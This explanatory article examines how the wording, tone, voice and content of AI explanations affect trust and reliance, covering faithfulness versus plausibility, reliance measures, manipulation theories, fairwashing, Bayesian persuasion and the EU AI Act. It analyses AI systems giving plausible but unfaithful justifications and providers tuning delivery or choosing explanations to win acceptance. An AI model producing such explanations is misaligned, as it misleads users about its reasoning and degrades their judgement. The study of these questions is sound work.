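# Persuasive and non-biased explanations from AI systems: how wording, tone, voice and gesture affect trust and judgement

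## What AI explanations are and how trust in them is measured

An AI explanation is the set of reasons an AI system gives for an answer, a prediction or a recommendation. Some systems highlight the words or the part of an image that most influenced a decision. Chatbots write their reasons in sentences, and some assistants speak them aloud or present them through an animated face or a robot's body. People use these reasons to decide whether to accept the answer, so a good explanation can improve their judgement. An explanation that is merely attractive can persuade them without improving it. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy study whether an explanation can be effective and persuasive without manipulating the recipient.

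### Content and delivery

Suppose an AI system tells a person that an email is fake, based on two facts: the sender's address is not the bank's, and the link leads to a week-old website. Here are three ways to word this explanation.

- Plain: "This email looks fake. The sender's address is not the bank's, and the link leads to a week-old website."
- Authoritative: "This email is a fake. Two facts settle the matter: the sender's address is not the bank's, and the link leads to a week-old website."
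- Warm: "Good thing you checked before clicking! This one looks fake, I'm afraid. The sender's address is not the bank's, and the link leads to a week-old website."

All three versions above have the same content (the reasons given) but differ in delivery (how the system gives them). Delivery has three channels, and these versions differ only in the verbal one, the choice of words. A speaking assistant adds vocal delivery, the sound of the voice. A robot or an animated character adds non-verbal delivery, which includes gaze, face, gesture, distance and timing. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) draw much the same line between a message and its delivery, but they count praise as part of the message. It makes more sense to count it as delivery, because praise for the user is no reason to think the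 email is fake.

The distinction between content and delivery is also unclear when wording expresses certainty. "Two facts settle the matter" expresses more certainty than "looks fake", and the claim that the facts settle the matter can be false even if both facts are true. A hedge (a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably") indicates how likely a claim is, so removing it changes what the reader learns. Appeals to authority raise the same difficulty. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) separates wording that suggests outside evidence, such as a mention of an "official notice", from a link that lets the reader inspect the notice. To measure the effect of delivery alone, an experimenter has to keep all such claims constant, which is difficult.

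A persuasive explanation is one that is designed to win acceptance for an answer, or that in fact raises acceptance. A non-biased explanation favours acceptance no more than the evidence warrants, in both content and delivery. A neutral explanation uses plain, restrained wording, but it can still be biased. The plain version above would be biased if the bank sent some of its mail through an outside firm with a different address and the system left this out, because a reader who knew about the firm would give the first reason much less weight.

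### Faithful and plausible explanations

The two reasons about the email could both be true and still misreport how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example of plausibility alone is a system with an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, that writes a justification after the decision. This training teaches the component what a good reason sounds like, but it doesn't guarantee any connection between the component's text and the computation behind the answer.

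If the system flagged the email because it contained the word "urgent", which appeared in most of the fakes in its training data, then an explanation that cites the address and the link is plausible and true of the email, but unfaithful. Conversely, a printout of several thousand numerical weights, in which the hour of sending counts for more than the address, might show exactly what happened inside the system but convince nobody.

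An unfaithful explanation matters even when the answer is right and the reasons hold, mostly because it can mislead the reader about how the system will handle the next email. A reader who believes that the system checks addresses will trust it on a message that can only be judged by its address, and there it may fail. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. The paper also argues that the way developers train large language models (the systems behind chatbots) favours plausibility over faithfulness.

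Nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests to check whether an explanation is faithful to it. One simple test is to delete the word that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, so sounding convincing is not a reason to distrust it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored explanations from a range of models on both qualities, with GPT-4o as the judge of plausibility, and found that the two scores rose together. The sample was small, and the paper advises caution. However, readers can't tell from how an explanation sounds whether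 it is faithful.

### Trust, reliance and a hundred cases

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements such as "I trusted my advisor". Reliance is whether people actually follow the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and describe how trust and reliance can differ. A person may put high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice, or may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should.

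Counting how often people follow the advice doesn't show that either, because some advice is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Discrimination is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice. The following invented example illustrates these measures with round numbers.

An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of people sees its answers with plain explanations, and a similar group sees them with persuasive ones. People who reject an answer give the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer makes their decision correct.

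| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Right answers rejected: underreliance | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers followed: overreliance (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected: errors caught | 12 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 80 − 40 = 40 | 95 − 80 = 15 |

With the persuasive explanations, accuracy rises from 76 to 80, but errors caught fall from 12 to 4 and overreliance doubles. The explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy and a failure in one that reported only overreliance, though both results would be correct. The second group is no more accurate than a person who accepts every answer unread, and it has lost most of its value as a check on the AI.

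Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the system is right. Write $p$ for the system's accuracy, $H$ for the share of right answers that people follow and $F$ for the share of wrong answers that they follow. The share of correct decisions is then

$$pH + (1-p)(1-F).$$

Moving from plain to persuasive explanations raises $H$ by 0.15 and $F$ by 0.40, so persuasion increases the number of correct decisions only when $0.15p$ exceeds $0.40(1-p)$, that is, when the system is right more than about 73% of the time. If the same people with the same habits used a system that was right in 60 cases out of 100, they would make 72 correct decisions with plain explanations and 65 with persuasive ones. The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. In the original example, where the system is right 80% of the time, persuasion prevents 12 wrongful rejections and adds 8 wrongful acceptances.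 If a wrongful acceptance does more than one and a half times the harm of a wrongful rejection, plain explanations are better even at that accuracy.

At the break-even point, the two groups would be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can hide such differences and recommends signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Sensitivity, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, measures how well they tell the two apart, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, measures how readily they say yes. It is zero for a person with no leaning and negative for a person inclined to accept. In the example, plain explanations give a $d'$ of 1.09 and a $c$ of −0.29, while persuasive ones give 0.80 and −1.24. People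 given persuasive explanations are therefore somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and much readier to accept either. The drop in sensitivity looks far steeper in percentage points (40 to 15) than in $d'$ (about a quarter), partly because percentages bunch up near 100, so two papers using different measures could describe the same behaviour and seem to disagree about how much harm the persuasion did.

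Follow rates measured in real experiments vary widely. In a quiz experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people went along with an AI persuader in 88.6% of cases when it argued for the right answer and in 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of deepfakes (faked videos), and examined the cases where the AI advice contradicted a person's first judgement. People switched to the advice in 34% of those cases when it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% when it was wrong. They therefore followed wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a discrimination of only 14 points. They also followed advice much less often than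 anyone in the invented example, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the example includes cases where person and machine agreed from the start.

The stubbornness cost them accuracy, and this is the best argument for persuasion that the numbers offer. In one of the datasets the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so, as Berger and colleagues point out, simply taking more of the advice would have helped, with no improvement in discrimination at all. An explanation that pushes indiscriminately can still leave people better off on average. What one would like is an explanation that raises $H$ and leaves $F$ alone or lowers it. (Whether one that raises both also counts as manipulation is a matter on which philosophers disagree.)

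The hundred-case table, like many real studies, doesn't record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. The first group might have already reached all 64 of the right answers they "followed" on their own, in which case the system and its explanations had no effect. The standard count of overreliance has the same flaw, because it includes people who start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong, even though the advice didn't change their answers.

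Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer, showed the AI's advice, then collected a second answer. This design allows two more precise measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Only about half of the reviewed studies used these measures, while 16 reported plain decision accuracy. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or online crowd workers, so the rates at which they followed AI advice may not apply to professionals.

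### Why delivery might change acceptance

Unlike these measures, several psychological theories explain why people would accept the same two facts about an email more readily in one tone than in another. The theories differ on when this should happen.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, is the best-known model of persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the "central route" and respond to the arguments. People who lack either motivation or ability take the "peripheral route" and go by surface cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. According to Vonschallen and colleagues' summary of the model, attitudes formed through the peripheral route tend to be more temporary and easier to change.

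In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested how a product's importance to readers changes what persuades them. They showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and either famous athletes or ordinary citizens as endorsers, and they made the product matter a lot or a little to the students. Argument quality affected attitudes more when the product mattered, while the endorser affected them more when it didn't.

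For AI explanations, the model predicts that an authoritative or warm delivery will persuade people most when they are hurried, bored or unable to follow the subject, and least when they have a stake in the answer and can check the reasons. Among people on the peripheral route, it should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, since the tone is the same for both. This is awkward for designers, since people often consult an AI system precisely because they can't judge the matter themselves, and then caring about the answer isn't enough to put them on the central route.

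Like the elaboration likelihood model, the rival heuristic-systematic model has two modes of processing, but both can run at the same time, so a cue can sway someone who is reading carefully. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued instead for a single route, in which an argument and a confident tone are both evidence, and people weigh either one as far as they are willing and able. If attentive, motivated people turn out to respond to tone as much as careless ones do, that will count against the elaboration likelihood model, at least in its simple form, and fit its rivals better.

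The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, which means roughly that the things he called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. They took confidence as a sign of knowledge, and in the third experiment an advisor's confidence also affected how many correct judgments they thought he had made.

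People have some reason to trust confident advisors, since confidence and accuracy often go together in humans, if sometimes weakly. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when they don't. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional advisor, who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. The advisor was either right or wrong on the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight after each one. With this clear feedback, confidence helped accurate advisors, but confident, inaccurate advisors received low credibility ratings. In a second study, where feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an advisor's track record when the advisor sounded more confident.

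Confident wording from an AI should therefore raise trust and reliance, for wrong answers as well as right ones, as long as people can't easily tell which are which. With quick and clear feedback, the effect should shrink, and it should reverse if the system is often wrong. The effect may also depend on the person. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. An average effect of confident wording may therefore hide opposite effects in two groups of people.

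The effect of warmth needs a different theory. B.J. Fogg, who studied persuasive technology, argued that computers can work as social actors. In his account, people automatically respond socially to a machine that displays personality, emotion or a social role, even though they know it is a machine. Praise, politeness and signs of similarity should therefore influence people as they do when they come from a human. A voice or a face adds social cues, so spoken and embodied explanations should influence people more than text does, but the theory is vague about how much more. Vonschallen and colleagues observe that frameworks of this kind list persuasive strategies without explaining how persuasion unfolds, and a list isn't enough to predict which cue will have more influence when two conflict.

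That becomes a problem with the machine heuristic, which predicts the opposite. The heuristic comes from the MAIN model, communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar's account of how features of a technology trigger mental shortcuts about credibility. People assume that machines are objective and precise and have no personal motives, so they should believe a result more readily when they notice that it came from a machine. If the heuristic is strong, the plain version of the email answer should do best, since it sounds most like the output of an instrument, and "Good thing you checked before clicking!" should make the system less credible. The advantage should be largest on tasks that resemble measurement or calculation and smallest where people want understanding or tact. Like the confidence heuristic, it depends on the source and not on whether a particular answer is right, so a plain, mechanical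 delivery could also lead to overreliance.

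## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers more than a dozen definitions and gives objections to most of them. The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a single case, and a mild case shows their differences best.

Suppose a customer asks an energy company's voice assistant which tariff to choose. It recommends the fixed tariff because her household uses most of its electricity in winter, when variable prices tend to rise, and because the tariff has no exit fee. Both reasons are true, and the assistant did base its recommendation on them. It speaks in a warm, unhurried and very confident voice. The company tested several voices on its customers and kept the one that led the most people to accept its recommendations.

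### Four tests on one case

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Rational persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who hears an argument or a threat normally knows how they are being influenced.

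The customer can hear the voice, but she probably doesn't notice how much it adds to her confidence in the tariff, and she knows nothing of the company's trials. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. They call this plausibly manipulative because, although diners can see where the food is, the arrangement is meant to work without their noticing. They regard nutrition labels as innocent because labels make people slow down and think. By that standard, the assistant's voice is plausibly manipulative too. The company might still be entitled to use it, because Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation.

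The usual objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager wants and how he is trying to get it. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open cases are failed attempts at concealment, and they argue that people who know about an influence can allow for it as they would any other. This reply is weak for nagging, which doesn't depend on concealment. It is also doubtful for voices, since a customer may know why the company picked a voice and still find it just as reassuring. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adds the practical worry that if awareness cancels manipulation, people will tend to respond by educating victims instead of disciplining manipulators. The energy company, for example, could mention its voice trials on a help page and otherwise change nothing.

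Researchers also disagree about the harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues think it threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own decisions. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, neither of which works as well as people imagine. It doesn't cover the customer's case, because she hears two reasons and may well think about them. If the idea includes any non-rational influence, it covers far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who dress up for interviews to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify. It would be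 odd to call that manipulation, and giving a company's assistant a warm voice seems very similar.

It is harder to classify the confidence in the assistant's voice, because that depends on the system's record. If the assistant sounds sure only when it is very likely to be right, its tone is evidence, and a customer who relies on it is reasoning well. If it sounds equally sure about everything, she can learn nothing about the tariff from its tone. Some philosophers have therefore stopped defining manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, and define it instead as influence that makes people respond worse to their reasons. This definition leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones the customer is aware of or the ones she would have if she knew more about tariffs, which can favour opposite choices.

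El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper mostly from Google researchers, adapt these ideas to the output of AI systems. They define two kinds of output, both likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour:

- Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
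- Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

Neither definition requires concealment or intention, which makes them easier to apply to AI systems, whose intentions (if any) are unclear. The tariff explanation fits the definition of rational persuasion because its facts are relevant and true. It also fits part of the definition of manipulation because the voice exploits the confidence heuristic. El-Sayed and colleagues expect such mixtures and admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

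Whether the warm voice is manipulative therefore depends on whether it degrades decisions, which an experiment could partly answer. It does if customers who hear it become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The result would be harder to interpret if it matched the hundred-case table, where persuasion raised accuracy but people caught fewer errors. El-Sayed and colleagues join autonomy, quality and integrity with "and/or", so damage to autonomy alone would be enough to make the voice manipulative. Susser and colleagues would ask whether the effect was hidden, and could accept that the voice was manipulative but justified.

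A simpler test is whether the explanation deceives people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. The tariff explanation passes this test, provided its tone doesn't mislead. If the system is right about tariffs seven times in ten but always sounds certain, it misleads customers even if every sentence is true.

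The philosopher Robert Noggle has a broader version, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Examples include fear out of proportion to the danger and too much attention to something that hardly matters. A customer who comes away feeling that the assistant cares about her may have a faulty emotion in this sense. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* (2021) calls this trickery account the most influential one and grants that it avoids the counterexamples to the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, but rejects it. Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for it, because they put pressure on people without tricking them. The account also has difficulty with companies, because in Noggle's original version the ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts. By that standard, a company tricks nobody if it sincerely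 believes its customers ought to feel cared for, or if it has never thought about the matter.

By Klenk's own test, the thoughtless company is manipulative. He defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person, so the test depends on why the influencer chose a particular means. Klenk applies it to organisations that explain their algorithms. An organisation that makes a video to win favour with users is manipulating them, even if every word in the video is accurate, but one that makes a video because videos help people learn is not. The energy company fails the test because it chose its voice by how many customers accepted. It would have passed if it had chosen the voice that left customers best able to repeat the reasons and say when they wouldn't apply, even if that was the same voice.

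Many people will find it hard to believe that one of two identical recordings could be manipulative and the other not. Klenk also accepts the even odder conclusion that a sincere attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative if it fails, while a cynical attempt is manipulative even if it happens to enlighten everyone. He compares this to deception, where a deceiver can accidentally make people believe the truth. It's also unclear whose motives count when engineers, marketers and lawyers all helped shape the voice. Klenk tentatively answers that the aim to reveal reasons needn't be the only motive or the main one, but it must be a real cause of the choice, one that would have led to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. For groups and artificial systems, he suggests that function or purpose might stand in for intention.

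Despite these problems, the indifference test is probably the most useful of the four for AI explanations. It applies even when the content is true and the delivery isn't hidden, and a company's own trials are good evidence of what it was trying to achieve. But it doesn't help customers, who can't tell a company's motives from the voice they hear.

### Many correct explanations for one decision

The energy company is responsible for picking a voice by its effect on sales, even though no voice is free of influence. The company might answer that it had to pick some voice. Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice appears that steer people without forcing them) make the same argument. For example, a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even one who gives both has to put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers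 this argument with the case of a man on a crowded subway car who is going to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

The provider also has to choose which explanation to give, since more than one can be true. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, discusses the disagreement problem, in which different techniques for explaining an AI system often give different explanations of the same decision, and a single technique can give several. The paper uses the example of a rejected loan applicant from an Australian credit dataset. It compares counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the application that would have led the model to approve it. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. Another changed only the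 figure for other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex, and another found no explanation.

These explanations don't contradict each other, because many different changes can alter the same decision. Goethals and colleagues, following earlier work by Bordt and colleagues, say that a model's decision generally has no "true internal reason" by which to choose between them. Techniques that rank features by importance each make their own assumptions, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for a decision among a model's inputs.

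A provider with something to hide can exploit this by switching techniques or changing a technique's settings. If the technique involves chance, the provider can run it repeatedly until it produces a convenient explanation. Every explanation it gives will be technically correct. DiCE, a counterfactual algorithm, even lets its operator list the features that may appear in explanations. If a bank's model discriminates by sex and the bank leaves sex off the list, no applicant will learn of the discrimination from an explanation. A woman who is refused a loan may be told, perhaps truthfully, that she would have got it with twice the income. Researchers call this fairwashing. A provider could also choose explanations for profit. For example, a recruitment site could tell a candidate that she would have got an interview if she knew Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course.

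These are scenarios, and Goethals and colleagues don't estimate how often providers do such things. They add that the variety of explanations can be useful when both sides want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own company's model. Research they cite indicates that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. On Klenk's view, this can be manipulative even without bad faith. He mentions developers who offer a form of transparency only because their software library happened to include it.

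### Four readings of "non-biased"

If a decision has many correct explanations, an explanation must be more than correct to be non-biased. People might mean at least four things by "non-biased".

| Reading | Requirement | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The reasons are the ones that produced the answer | A justification made up afterwards | Picking the most convenient of several faithful explanations |
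| Balanced | Every option gets a fair hearing | Praising the fixed tariff and leaving out the variable one | Making a bad option look as good as a good one |
| Worded alike | Tone and form are the same whatever the answer | A warmer voice for the tariffs that earn the company most | Sounding certain about everything |
| Calibrated | Wording and tone are as strong as the evidence | Sounding certain about a 70% chance | Holding back some of the evidence |

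The tariff explanation is faithful but not balanced, because the customer hears nothing in favour of the variable tariff. If the assistant uses the same voice for every recommendation, its explanations are worded alike, but they are calibrated only if the assistant is correct about as often as its tone suggests.

The four requirements conflict, so an explanation cannot always meet all of them. Balance suits a choice that depends on what the customer wants, such as how much she minds an unpredictable bill, but making an equally strong case that a fake email is genuine would mislead the reader. Uniform wording is easy to check by swapping the answer and seeing whether anything else changes. However, it conflicts with calibration, because the user needs to know whether the system is 55% or 99% confident. Faithfulness and calibration can also conflict. If the system flagged the email only because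 of the word "urgent", a faithful explanation would give the reader a poor reason for a well-supported answer.

Calibration comes closest to the idea that an explanation should encourage acceptance no more than the evidence warrants. One can roughly measure it by asking listeners, after they hear the explanation, how likely they think each answer is to be right, and comparing their estimates with how often the answers are right. The listeners have to do the rating because the same tone may sound certain to one person and polite to another. A non-biased explanation is therefore possible in the sense that a provider can get closer to it and check its progress, though an explanation with no influence beyond its facts is probably impossible. But calibration has a large gap, noted in the last column of the table.

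### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how someone can steer a perfectly rational person without lying. In the standard example, retold in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025), a prosecutor designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible from a judge who wants to reach the right verdict.

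Suppose that the fixed tariff suits 30 in every 100 customers, and that a customer accepts it if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her. Without any explanation, every customer would reject it. If the company told each customer everything it knew, 30 would accept. The company wants more to accept and won't lie, but it can decide how the assistant constructs its explanations. It programs the assistant to look for two true points in the tariff's favour and present them if it finds them. By adjusting how thoroughly the assistant searches, the company ensures that it finds two points for all 30 customers whom the tariff suits and for 30 of the other 70.

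| | Tariff suits | Tariff doesn't suit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears a favourable explanation and accepts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Hears none and rejects | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A customer who hears a favourable explanation is as likely to be in one group of 30 as in the other. Her chance is exactly 50%, so she accepts. If the assistant found favourable points for a share $q$ of the customers whom the tariff doesn't suit, her chance would be

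$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q},$$

which is at least 0.5 only when $q$ is 3/7 or less.

Of every 100 customers, 60 accept the tariff, but it suits only 30 of them. The other 40 rightly reject it, so 70 customers decide correctly. The same number would have decided correctly if everyone had rejected the tariff without listening. Full disclosure would have made all 100 decisions correct, but the company would have got only 30 acceptances. No other scheme gets the company more than 60. If customers accept only when the tariff has at least a 50% chance of suiting them, it must suit at least half of those who accept, and it suits only 30 customers in total. In general, the highest possible acceptance rate is the share of customers whom the product suits divided by the minimum chance of it suiting them that they require before accepting.

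The company designed the explanation to give the customer less information than it could have, but it didn't lie to her or rely on bad reasoning. She knows how the assistant works and that the company wants her to accept, and she correctly concludes that her chance is 50%. The explanation is calibrated, in that it leaves her as confident as she should be given what she has heard. Calibration would rule out this scheme only if the explanation had to match all the evidence the company holds, including what it chose not to present.

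The scheme doesn't count as manipulation under the tests of deception, hidden influence or bypassing reason. It does under Klenk's test, because the company chose the search rule to maximise acceptance. Peng and colleagues recommend the same technique, Bayesian persuasion, for self-driving cars that signal to human drivers at junctions by edging forward. They consider it transparent and non-manipulative because the drivers know the signalling policy in advance. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the car's signals are meant to make the other driver take care, which is also in that driver's interest, while the energy company wants a sale.

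The model makes strong assumptions. The company must fix its search rule before it looks at any customer's case, and can't break the rule afterwards. Both sides know the rule, the 30% figure and what the other side wants. The customer updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and she accepts when the odds are even. (If she refused at even odds, the company could use a share slightly below 3/7 and lose almost nothing.) Few real users know any of this about the systems they consult, which mostly leaves them worse off. If customers took any favourable explanation as proof, the company could send one to everybody, and 70 customers in 100 would accept by mistake.

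The model does not include tone, but one can work out what effect tone would have. If a warm, sure voice led customers to accept at a 40% chance instead of 50%, the company could get 75 of every 100 customers to accept. Only 55 of the 100 would then decide correctly, fewer than if they had all refused to listen.

Distrust has the opposite effect. Peng and colleagues add a trust level $\theta$, between 0 and 1, so that a person moves only part of the way from her prior belief to the one that the signal justifies:

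$$\text{belief} = (1-\theta)\times\text{prior} + \theta\times\text{justified belief}.$$

Peng and colleagues prove that no signal can persuade a customer whose trust is below some level. In the tariff example that level is 2/7, or about 0.29, and a customer below it would reject the tariff even after a perfectly reliable explanation. A customer with $\theta = 0.5$ accepts only if the explanation justifies a belief of 70% or more. Peng and colleagues assume the company knows this, so it has to make its explanations more informative to sell her the tariff. About 87 in 100 such customers then decide correctly, compared with 70 in 100 of those who trust the company completely. In this model, once customers trust the company enough to be persuadable, making them more trusting helps only the company.

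### The EU prohibition

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems, but only in severe cases. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, sets several conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
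- As a result, people take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote was almost the same, except that harm had only to be "likely".

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in the same month. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover. In the Commission's reading, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to weigh it and decide. It may appeal to emotions as well as to reason. Manipulation mostly relies on covert techniques that undermine autonomy. This is close to Susser and colleagues' account, but the Act also requires significant harm.

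The energy company's assistant almost certainly doesn't break this rule. A customer on the wrong tariff may overpay a little, which is hardly significant harm. It would also be hard to prove that a pleasant voice appreciably impaired her ability to decide, or that she would have chosen differently without it. The ban doesn't cover most persuasive explanations, for the same reasons. The case would be stronger against an assistant that used false certainty to talk a desperate borrower into a ruinous loan, or a patient out of treatment. The search rule that produced 30 mistaken acceptances per 100 customers would probably be lawful under this article too, since it involves no false statement and doesn't impair the customer's reasoning.

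## Experiments on the wording and tone of written explanations

The tariff example relies on the assumption that a warm, confident voice leads customers to accept a recommendation on weaker evidence. Researchers test whether wording affects readers in the same way by writing several versions of one explanation, giving them to different groups at random, and comparing what the groups do. Hedges usually make people less likely to follow advice, and jokes can make an argument less convincing. Friendly wording made people agree more in one experiment and less in another. Most other changes of tone had effects too small for the experiments to detect.

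### One explanation in several tones

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, ran one of the broadest tests of tone. They used a language model to write explanations in a neutral tone and then in formal, authoritative, humorous, and either casual or romantic versions. Their participants were online crowd workers in English-speaking countries, each of whom did one of three tasks:

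- Films: 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch seven invented films. The "explanation" was a short AI-written advertisement.
- Contested topics: 338 people rated their agreement with five proposals on topics such as school uniforms and zoos. The explanation always argued in favour.
- Reoffending: 215 people read the profiles of ten defendants from a Florida court dataset and estimated, from 1 to 10, the risk that each would reoffend within two years. The explanation was an AI risk score with reasons.

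Everyone went through the same items three times, first with no explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in a randomly assigned tone. One group in each task saw the neutral version again in the last round. For each person $u$, the effect of tone is the average change in rating between the second and third rounds,

$$d_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u}\left(s^{3}_{i,u} - s^{2}_{i,u}\right),$$

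where $I_u$ is the set of items the person saw and $s^{2}$ and $s^{3}$ are the ratings in those rounds. Okoso and colleagues then compared the groups. In the table, $F$ compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and $p$ is the probability of getting an $F$ at least that large if tone had no effect.

| Task | Measure | $F$ | $p$ | Did tones differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
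| Films | Wish to watch | 1.60 | 0.18 | Not detectably |
| Contested topics | Agreement | 4.40 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Contested topics | Confidence in own view | 2.45 | 0.046 | Yes, narrowly |
| Contested topics | Self-rated knowledge | 0.89 | 0.47 | Not detectably |
| Reoffending | Risk estimate | 0.17 | 0.95 | Not detectably |
| Reoffending | Confidence in own estimate | 2.52 | 0.042 | Yes, narrowly |

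The clearest result was on agreement with contested proposals, where humour did significantly worse than the neutral, formal and authoritative tones. No other two tones differed significantly. The neutral explanations had moved people towards the proposals, and the humorous ones moved them back. Okoso and colleagues think the jokes made the arguments seem less serious and so less credible. The authoritative version won no more agreement than the neutral one, although it should have done best if people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

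The two results on confidence are harder to use because both only just reached significance, and follow-up tests found no pair of tones that clearly differed. In the reoffending task, the pair closest to a significant difference was casual and neutral ($p = 0.072$). Tone seems to have affected how sure people were of their risk estimates, but the experiment doesn't show which tone was responsible.

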